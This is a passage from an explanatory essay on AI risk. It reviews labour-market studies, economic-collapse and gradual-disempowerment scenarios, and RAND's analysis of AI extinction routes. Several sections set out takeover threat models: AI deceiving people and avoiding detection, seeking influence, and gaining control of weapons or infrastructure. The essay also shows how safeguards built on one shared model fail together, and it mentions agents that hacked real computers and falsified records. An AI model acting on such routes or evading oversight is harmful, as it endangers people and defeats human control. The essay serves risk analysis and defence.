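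A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the nonprofit RAISE US found 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs. As Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs*, the US would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path, but it has 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes mostly from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

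This comparison can't show that AI caused the change, because the gap between real jobs and the old trend includes the effects of everything that has happened since 2019. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the timing doesn't separate the effects of AI and interest rates very well. RAISE US also has some reason to emphasise the problem, because it exists to help workers adapt to AI (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

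The best evidence for an effect of AI comes from payroll records covering millions of US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with workers of the same age in other occupations. By June 2026, employment in the first group was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the second. This gap is relative, so the actual change in the first group's employment depends on what happened in the second. If employment in the second group had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the first.

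Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. The losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to assist them. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, and it's harder to explain by interest rates alone. The gap among young workers also remained after the researchers excluded technology companies and accounted for interest rates and remote work.

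But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began to appear before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler reach a different conclusion about remote work. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that once they separated the effects of AI and working from home, the AI effect on junior hiring largely disappeared. The two effects are hard to separate because AI can often help with the same computer jobs that people can do at home. The studies use different data and end at different times, so an AI effect that grew in 2026 could appear in the payroll records but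 not in the older hiring data.

Statistics Canada also found little evidence that AI was to blame for weak youth hiring, which may have other causes, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). An earlier study from the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. If AI had replaced workers on a large scale, employment should have fallen in the most exposed occupations, but overall growth could still hide weaker hiring of young people.

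Other Canadian research is mostly consistent with Statistics Canada's result. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by the middle of 2026. Few teenagers have the office jobs that AI does best. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had increasing trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. Statistics Canada's result therefore makes a large, general effect unlikely, but a smaller one in certain jobs is still possible. The result is also weak evidence about the US, where companies may have adopted AI faster.

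There is less agreement about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies were adjusting employment rather than base pay, but Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found slower real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily and no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work at the investment firm Apollo, estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of at least $28 billion a year. That is about $4,800 each, a serious loss for a low-paid worker. The total is only about 0.1% of US output, compared with the 6% of national income that moved in the wage example.

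These studies also bear on the later mortgage crisis in Citrini's story, which requires well-paid people with large loans to lose their jobs. So far, the people most likely to have been harmed are 23-year-olds whom companies didn't hire, and few of them have a mortgage. In France, Banque de France's *Generative AI* found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but departures had also fallen more, and companies that used AI intensively had similar total employment to others. Slower hiring can do lasting harm to young people's careers without causing a sudden fall in spending, though it could still be an early sign of layoffs.

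### What governments would have to get wrong

The economic story doesn't require AI to have goals of its own, so better alignment would do little to prevent a spending collapse. The story also assumes that governments and central banks would fail to respond, which is harder to defend because they have acted quickly before. In April 2020, the pandemic pushed US unemployment up to 14.8%, but households' total disposable income rose that month because the government sent people money. This shows that a rich country can replace lost wages within weeks, but not that one would do so for decades, since almost everyone expected the pandemic to end.

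A permanent loss of wages would be harder to deal with. Governments that rely on income and payroll taxes would lose revenue just as more people needed help, so they would have to tax profits more or borrow. Some countries might lose jobs while the profits went abroad. If American AI systems replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, the Philippine government would have to support those workers, but much of the money would go to companies it couldn't easily tax.

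Irwin and Brown describe an alternative to cash transfers, proposed by Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The wages would support spending in much the same way as a transfer, and people would also have jobs.

### Why a depression would not kill everyone

Citrini's scenario would be terrible for millions of people, but its unemployment rate is only slightly higher than the 10% that the US reached in October 2009. The Great Depression was far worse. Between 1929 and 1933, US output fell by more than a quarter and unemployment rose to about 25%, but the population still grew. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux found in *Life and Death During the Great Depression* (2009) that US life expectancy rose in the worst years.

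A depression leaves farms, power stations and hospitals standing, and people go without things mainly because they can't pay for them. A fall in spending wouldn't kill everyone, because some people, such as subsistence farmers, depend very little on the world economy.

An economic crisis could still kill several million people, which would meet Chin's definition of a catastrophe. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the main cause was rural workers' wages falling far behind the price of rice, rather than a severe shortage of food. If AI destroyed the incomes of many poor people and nobody helped them, some could starve even if there was plenty of food.

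A depression could also weaken defences against the other dangers. Governments might cut disease surveillance, and AI companies might cut testing or monitoring. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so they helped fund a centre in Moscow to give those scientists civilian work. Mass unemployment can also damage politics. In Germany, the depression of the 1930s helped bring the Nazis to power. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, told Boak that mass unemployment "could destabilize our country and our democracy".

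A slump might make people safer in one respect, because AI companies would have less money for chips and data centres. That could delay more dangerous systems and give researchers longer to work on controlling them. The delay would be much shorter if governments paid for the development themselves, as they might if they feared falling behind a military rival.

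## Could people lose out in an economy that keeps growing?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which economic output keeps rising while AI does more and more of the work. People slowly lose influence over the institutions that govern their lives, without any attack or AI takeover. During a depression, companies and governments still want people back at work because the economy can't recover without them, but in this future that stops being true. Gradual disempowerment worries many AI safety researchers more than a crash does, because people couldn't simply wait for it to end.

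### Half the wages from ten times the output

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so workers earn 60. AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000, while the labour share falls to 3%. Workers now earn 30, half as much as before. The labour share would have had to be 6% for them to still earn 60.

The rest of the income goes to owners. In the last column below, the government takes a tenth of the owners' income and pays it to workers.

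| | Before AI | After AI, no sharing | After AI, with a 10% tax on owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Transfers to workers | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 30 | 127 |
| Owners' total income | 40 | 970 | 873 |

With the tax, everyone is much richer than before. A tax of just over 3% would be enough to replace the lost wages. Workers would receive the same 97 without any tax if they owned a tenth of the capital.

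Most people now own very little capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would most likely come from giving everyone a stake in capital or from a basic income funded by capital taxes.

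The type of tax matters too. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), taxes on wealth reduced inequality, while taxes on flows of income left it about the same as with no policy. A tax on AI profits also reduced output to about 78% of its untaxed level once AI suppliers reacted. If the tax in the example reduced output by the same proportion, workers would still receive about 99, compared with 60 originally.

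But even when workers receive 127, their share of all income has fallen from 60% to less than 13%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live better than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs.

### Would the labour share really fall that far?

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while the share falls from 60% to 50%, total wages rise from 60 to 100. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labour share in twelve industrial economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it somewhat would raise pay. This estimate is reassuring about small declines, but less so about a fall to 3%.

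The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, has worked out what happens at the extreme. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every job and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. A worker is then worth the computing power that it would take to replace them. Employers won't pay more than that, but they will pay something, because computing power isn't free. If H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers and Q is the amount the economy has, then

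labour share ≤ H / (Q + H).

The limit on the labour share is 50% when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times H. The labour share therefore approaches zero as Q grows relative to H, but average wages in the model end up higher than they were before AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a worse outcome. If companies can add AI workers much faster than factories and infrastructure, there will be too many workers for the available physical resources, and human wages could fall below what people need to live. The main disagreement is about what stays scarce. In Restrepo's model, output grows in step with computing power, which keeps a worker's contribution valuable. If land or materials limit output instead, an additional worker adds very little.

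People may also want some things only from other people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives the example of a concert, where part of the point is that humans are performing. It illustrates the effect with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction,

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work. Human work can never provide more than a tenth as much satisfaction as machines. But people tire of machine-made goods as these become plentiful, and human work stays scarce. With L fixed at 1, raising K from 1 to 10 increases labour's share of spending from 9% to 99%.

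Forethought still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because land and other natural resources will also stay scarce, and people and governments may spend without limit on contests such as lawsuits and arms races. Time is limited too, so people who spend an evening at a concert by human musicians miss astonishing entertainment made by machines. New jobs could slow the decline. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labour share recovers from about 40% to about 60% when enough new tasks for people appear.

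### Why institutions have had reasons to serve people

Lost wages would matter less if people could count on the government to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have all served people partly because these systems depended on people.

Companies need staff and customers, so workers can put pressure on them by striking or leaving, and consumers can do so by buying from somebody else. If AI does the work, the pressure from workers disappears, and the pressure from consumers weakens as people's share of spending falls.

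Culture has depended on people too. Ideas have survived only when people passed them on, and a group whose beliefs ruin its members tends to shrink or lose out to others. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without eating, raising children or holding down a job. A belief could therefore keep spreading even after it had badly hurt the people who held it.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who starves the population loses revenue and risks a revolt, which soldiers might refuse to put down. Machines that generate the revenue and do the policing would remove much of that risk.

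These three systems have kept one another in check partly because people were necessary to all of them, so the checks may weaken as people are replaced. Voters can make their government regulate a harmful industry, but companies that earn most of the national income can pay for lobbying and for media that favour them. A government that relies on their taxes has reason to listen, and can then pass laws that speed up the replacement of people.

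The nearest real examples are *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from natural resources. According to the resource curse hypothesis, countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that automation could bring a similar "intelligence curse" to advanced economies.

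*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the comparison by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries that spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government. They are better evidence that a state can stop needing its citizens' consent than that it will leave them poor. *Resolving the automation paradox* offers Norway as a counterexample because the country puts its oil profits into a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, so voters could decide what to do with the money before anyone else had taken control of it.

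### How farming could disappear

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario describes how absolute disempowerment could end in unintentional mass death. Humanoid robots become common in 2027. They are patient and good company, and many people come to see them as friends. Campaigners call the robots' treatment slavery, and some countries give robots legal rights. AI systems give such good advice that politicians promise to follow it, and later some AIs win office themselves.

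In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all the work, buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber human voters. In more and more places, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. Farming is abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining people have died of hunger or other effects of the machine economy, such as pollution that does not harm robots.

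Critch and Tsimerman present this as one plausible story, not a forecast. Some of its steps are economic, and others depend on what a government decides or fails to decide.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Robots do nearly every job more cheaply than people | Technology and economics |
| Robots become legal persons with their own income | Politics and law |
| Robots vote, hold office and outnumber human voters | Politics and law |
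| Solar panels earn landowners more than crops | Economics |
| Landowners may convert as much farmland as they like | Politics and law |
| Most people can't afford the food that remains | Economics, if they own little and nobody supports them |

The economic steps fit together reasonably well. Suppose machine operators will pay $5,000 a year for a hectare of land, and feeding one person takes a fifth of a hectare. The land needed to feed that person would cost $1,000 a year, which is more than somebody living on $2 a day earns. But if that person owned the land, they could grow food on it or collect the $1,000 in rent. Food prices would also rise as farms closed, making the remaining farms more profitable as long as people could afford the food.

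The land part of the story has a precedent. In the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted tenant farmers to make room for sheep, which were more profitable. The tenants didn't own the land, and few could vote. But many found work in cities or abroad, which the people in Critch and Tsimerman's story can't do.

The political steps are much harder to accept. Voters would have to give the vote to machines whose numbers can grow faster than the human population, and governments would have to let the food supply disappear while people could still object. The robots also promise to give their earnings to charity, and the story gives no reason why none of that money is spent on food.

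Chin draws a simpler version as a flowchart, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to survive. He concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

### Christiano's "whimper"

An earlier account of slow failure, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), depends less on wages. It starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, expected machine learning to make people far better at reaching the easily measured ones.

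Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported crime, and reports fall from 1,000 a month to 500. The system may have prevented crimes, or it may have made them harder to report. At first, officials notice when crimes have become harder to report, and they choose a better measure. As the systems become more complicated, officials need AI to check the measures, and that AI also works towards something easy to measure.

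Christiano extends this to companies, lawmakers and investors, in a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper". Profits rise because companies manipulate their customers. Shareholders grow rich on paper, but advisers persuade them that their money is having an effect when it isn't. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because for a while they really are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

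The second half of his post is closer to the disregard story. Some AI systems might seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. A war or natural disaster could then set off a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario requires AI systems that pursue the wrong targets, whereas the account by Kulveit and colleagues requires only that AI systems replace people, even if each system does what its owner asks. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely risks involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Voters and owners can't correct what they don't understand, so both accounts become more plausible in such a world.

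The change might begin with people who work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with human–AI teams before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win on speed but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be doing it. Researchers can tell from conversations that an assistant is distorting somebody's judgement, but not that society as a whole is losing control.

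### Could owners and voters keep control?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson thinks the economic argument has a large gap. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the income workers lose has to go to somebody, and by default it goes to the humans who own the capital. Competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%.

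Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, rather than everyone to lose power. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. He roughly estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

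This is a convincing objection to the claim that all humans would lose out, but it does little to reassure people without capital. Property rights also need somebody to enforce them. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends depends on courts and police continuing to recognise their shares. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. The British government still acts in the king's name, although he decides very little. But one king was executed and another deposed as the monarchy lost its power, which suggests that people at the top would resist.

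Davidson also describes a version of the argument that he considers stronger, in which people who hand more decisions to slightly misaligned AI get ahead of those who don't. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The cautious group's wealth grows by 5% a year. The wealth of the group that relies more on AI would grow by 20%, but its AI systems waste a tenth of the gains on projects worthless to people, leaving 18%. After 20 years, the cautious group owns about 9% of their combined wealth. People in the other group also have a motive to believe that the waste is harmless, since the AI systems are making them rich.

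Another proposal is to give everyone an AI that faithfully represents their interests. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could usually afford better ones. At present, someone who sues a large company at least faces other human minds. In future, that person's cheap model might face one with vastly more computing power. A company's AIs could share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs would have different goals. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people also need a state whose purpose is to empower them.

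He admits that nobody has a good theory of how AIs of unequal power would bargain, and that his own group had to cut back its experiments for lack of money. One commenter suggested the government could give each citizen an equally powerful representative in a kind of giant parliament. This would deal with the inequality only in a country whose government already wanted to share power.

If people lose out, voters might insist on a remedy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies are political. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that voting rights could survive while important decisions are made elsewhere. In this scenario, officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they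 would need to challenge the results.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that counteracts it. People notice what is happening to their society, argue about it and organise, sometimes violently. He expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. This makes a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely, but the people who resist may still lose.

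### When would people have to act?

Like a crash, gradual disempowerment depends little on AI systems' goals, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* treats it as a danger even if AI never seeks power. It does require several institutional failures. Ownership must stay concentrated, governments must fail to tax or share the gains, and those who hold back must lose out to competitors. These failures must also continue after people notice them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

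Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason to leave much of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for legislating early, before governments lose their incentive to act. Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring how much influence people still have, which would help whether the rest of the work happens now or later.

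Waiting makes sense for problems that people will still have the power to fix. It is riskier for taxes and ownership, because the people who would lose from a change may be much richer by then. Parliaments could act early without choosing a tax rate decades in advance. In the wage example, they could pass a law while workers still earned 60, with payments that rise automatically as the labour share falls.

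## Could any of these stories end in human extinction?

It is harder to argue that AI could cause extinction than collapse or disempowerment, because even the last survivors would have to die. About 8 billion people live across almost all of the world's land. Many depend on supermarkets and power stations, but others farm, fish or herd animals with little outside help. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995% of people. The survivors would also need to find one another, so 4,000 people in one valley would have better prospects than 4,000 scattered across the world in couples.

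Humanity's long survival suggests that natural disasters are unlikely to cause our extinction in the next century. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applies Laplace's law of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that something will happen in the next trial if it has not happened in n previous trials. Humans have survived at least the last 100 centuries, so the chance of natural extinction in the next one is at most about 1/102, or 1%. Counting the roughly 3,000 centuries our species has existed lowers the estimate to about 0.03%.

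This calculation assumes that the next century will resemble the earlier ones, none of which had powerful AI. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that any cause of extinction would have to be either historically very improbable or unprecedented. Estimates of the risk from AI are therefore very uncertain, and humanity's long survival does little to narrow them.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

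In May 2025, RAND, known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, which one convincing scenario would have disproved.

They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors didn't count as extinction. They examined three possible means: nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

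RAND's report considers three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, or AI might deceive the people who make those decisions or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The report concludes that none of these would plausibly cause extinction. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a war would still be among the worst disasters in history.

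RAND was less sure about disease. According to Scientific American, Vermeer's team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. RAND wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025). The laboratory trial with novices is weak evidence on this question because it tested only some of the early steps.

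RAND found that some industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and the amount needed is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. RAND calls the finding about industrial gases "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but says AI's role is unclear, so the study's most convincing route to extinction might not need AI.

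The three means could also combine. The Sociable quotes the report's warning that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, even a natural one. Assessing each means separately may therefore understate the danger.

RAND identified four things that an AI would need in all three cases:

1. an objective of causing human extinction
2. control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
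3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four to cause human extinction, but Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a little of the second and third when they broke into real computers and falsified some records. They did not show the fourth, because they relied on people for electricity and repairs.

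The first requirement, intent, seems to exclude the disregard story, in which nobody wants people dead. In the climate case, RAND argues that intent is necessary because an AI would have to hide such a huge project from human observers, which it could hardly do by accident. This argument is most convincing if people still have the power to stop the project. An AI that had already taken control would have nothing to hide, and its factories could ruin the atmosphere as a side effect.

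### One chain from start to finish

Sienicki and Sienicki examine the barriers between a first failure and a permanent outcome. Suppose, for example, that companies in dozens of countries use copies of one AI system to manage electricity and freight.

1. **Alignment fails.** The system has learned to keep deliveries moving whatever the cost.
2. **Evaluation fails.** Testers try out one copy at a time, so they never see how the copies behave together.
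3. **Containment fails.** Operators let the system control power stations because this makes it more useful.
4. **Governance fails.** Regulators notice that too many countries depend on one system, but none of them wants its own industry to fall behind.
5. **Intervention fails.** The copies start competing for fuel, which causes blackouts. Engineers could switch them off, but hospitals and water pumps now need the system, so they wait too long.
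6. **Recovery fails.** Telephones stop working, and repair crews can't find out where their spare parts are needed.

Any one of the first five barriers might have prevented the disaster if it had held. Independent backups for the hospitals, for example, would have let the engineers act sooner. The sixth step illustrates Sienicki and Sienicki's point that a society can still have the equipment and expertise it needs but lose the ability to coordinate them.

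By the end of the list, millions of people might have died, but humanity would still be far from extinct. People who never had electricity would notice little change, at least at first. Repair crews would eventually reach some of the power stations. Once the power fails, the AI system also stops working, so it can't harm the survivors any further.

### What multiplication leaves out

People can estimate the probability of a chain like this by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying them. The example below uses invented numbers and simplifies the chain to three safeguards.

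| Event | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| A widely used AI system acquires a dangerous goal | 20% |
| Testing fails to catch it | 10% |
| Limits on its access fail | 10% |
| Emergency shutdown fails | 10% |
| Nobody survives the resulting catastrophe | 5% |

The product is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. But this assumes that the three safeguards fail independently.

Suppose instead that all three use the same AI model to recognise danger, and that the model has a 10% chance of being blind to this particular one. If it is blind, each safeguard fails 91% of the time. If it isn't, each fails 1% of the time. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is still 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10%. The chance that all three fail, however, is

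0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 7.5%,

compared with 0.1% if they were independent. The chance of extinction rises to about one in 1,300, which is 75 times as high.

Testing each safeguard separately would give the same 10% in both cases, so an engineer would have to test them together to find the problem. Cappelen and colleagues compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where the danger gets through only if the holes line up. The holes tend to line up when safeguards share a model, a network or a mistaken assumption, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would help very little.

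The last number in the table, the 5% chance that nobody survives, may also depend on the others. An AI that has defeated three safeguards is probably more capable than average, and it may still be running after the catastrophe. If that raised the chance to 50%, the result would be about one in 130.

Probabilities of survival can also be misleading. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a catastrophe from which people would recover and a 1% chance of one from which they wouldn't. A new safeguard reduces these chances to 1% and 0.8%. People are safer, but their chance of recovering from a catastrophe if one happens falls from 90% to about 56%. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that this can happen because the safeguard mostly prevents the milder disasters.

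### An enemy that comes back

Most disasters weaken as they spread. An epidemic slows when the remaining people have less contact with one another, and hungry families can still grow food during an economic depression. An intelligent adversary, however, could look for survivors of its first attack and try another method.

Suppose people live in 1,000 separate groups, and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the groups' fates are independent, about ten will survive on average, and the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If the attacker strikes again and the second attack is just as effective, each group has only a one in 10,000 chance of surviving both, and the chance that none survives rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

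A real second attack would probably be less effective than the first, because the remaining groups would include those that were best hidden or hardest to reach, and they would know that somebody was trying to kill them. Still, the example shows why past plagues and wars are only a limited guide to a conflict with an AI that keeps attacking.

To kill any remaining survivors, an AI would have to outlast the society that runs it. RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. The AI would therefore need machines that could produce electricity, repair data centres and eventually make new chips, along with everything those tasks require.

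An AI with such an independent industry might have little reason to hunt for survivors. It might attack a modern state because that state could switch it off or build a rival, but a few hundred people on a remote island could do neither. They would be in danger mainly if the AI wanted them dead as an end in itself, or if its industry destroyed the conditions they needed to survive.

### How the four stories do on the test

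The disregard story suggests one way that even the last survivors could die. If an AI's industry kept expanding without limit, it could take over the farmland, change the climate or poison the air, and hiding would not protect anyone. For this to happen, the AI must already have defeated all organised resistance and its goal must still give it a reason to expand. We can't get the likelihood of this from Carlsmith's calculation, because it stops at disempowerment.

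Researchers who take an AI takeover seriously disagree about how many people it would kill. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a large share of people would die but that extinction seems unlikely, though he calls the subject very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people are unlikely to die passively while machines industrialise the planet, because they would fight back.

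Levin is right that people would resist if they could see what was happening. But resistance might fail early and leave most people alive under the AI's control, which would make Greenblatt's middle outcomes more likely. The outcome depends largely on how quickly people lose the ability to fight. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements over the death toll shouldn't change what people do now, since a takeover would be worth preventing either way.

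The misuse story is a less plausible route to extinction than its reputation suggests. A loner or a sect might want everyone dead, but they depend on society for food, electricity and transport. If their attack destroyed that society, they would probably be dead or helpless before they could reach the last isolated communities. States could do more, but few governments would want an attack that killed their own population. Misuse could lead to extinction if the attackers released an AI that carried on without them. The survivors would then face the same kind of threat as in the other stories about uncontrolled AI.

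If the AI in the judgment story resembles Ultron, it wants human extinction from the start, so it meets the first of RAND's four requirements and has a reason to go after the people on the remote island. It would still have to meet the other three requirements, and its motive is the least likely part of the story.

Of the four stories, economic collapse most clearly could not end in extinction, because a depression would barely affect subsistence farmers. A growing economy that no longer needs people is more dangerous. If it took all the land, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about the end of farming, it could kill the last survivors much as the paperclip maker would. This could happen only if people remained powerless throughout.

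### Means that nobody has thought of

The Existential Risk Observatory objects to the whole design of the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that researchers can't work out what a superintelligence much smarter than them would do by examining three weapons they already know about. A medieval general listing ways to destroy a city would not have included an atomic bomb.

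The Observatory also argues that RAND examined the wrong step. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI could likewise take control without killing everyone, then kill people later, by any method and over any length of time.

This is a good criticism of studies that look only for a single devastating attack. But Rotterdam was a case of conquest, and most Dutch people survived the occupation. An AI that had taken control would still need a reason to kill everyone, or at least a goal whose side effects would do so. The example is therefore much better evidence that disempowerment could come first than that extinction would follow.

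Commenters on the Observatory's article asked for a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. Their request is reasonable, because an argument that relies on unknown methods is almost impossible to test. If researchers show that one method wouldn't work, a believer can always say that a superintelligence would find another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not provide the evidence its title calls for. They have a stake in the debate, since their own critics say that their work will destroy the world, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

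A claim can be true even if nobody can test it. A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it, but that confidence comes from a long record of grandmasters beating beginners. There is no record of superintelligences fighting humanity. Both chess players also have to follow the same rules, and a superintelligence would likewise have to obey the laws of physics. It would need energy, materials and time, though we don't know how little of each might be enough.

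AI might cause extinction by a method that RAND didn't consider, so RAND's three cases may not be a complete list. But that possibility is a poor reason to be nearly certain of extinction. RAND's four requirements are more useful than its conclusions about particular weapons, because most of them would also apply to an unfamiliar method. Researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people, and they can watch for factories and power stations that no longer need human workers.

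The disagreement also matters for policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make known methods of killing harder, whoever tried to use them. They would offer much less protection against a method nobody has imagined. To prevent an AI from using such a method, people would have to keep control of the AI.

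## Which of the stories do researchers and the public believe?

In one large survey, about 3% of AI researchers named an existential threat as their main worry about AI. In another, half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think such an outcome is that likely and still worry more about something else.

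### What surveys have asked researchers

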